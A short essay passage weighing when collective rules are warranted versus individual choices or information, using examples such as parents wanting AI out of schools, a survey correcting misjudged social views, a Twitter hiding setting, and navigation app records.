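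These tests won't always favour the same policy. Parents who want AI out of schools have a case for a collective rule, because no parent can bring that about alone. Saudi men who misjudge their neighbours' views may only need to see the results of a survey. A Twitter user who keeps reading posts she dislikes might benefit from a setting that hides them, which she could turn on without anyone else's agreement. The records of a navigation app can probably be taken at face value, since very few users wish the app didn't exist.
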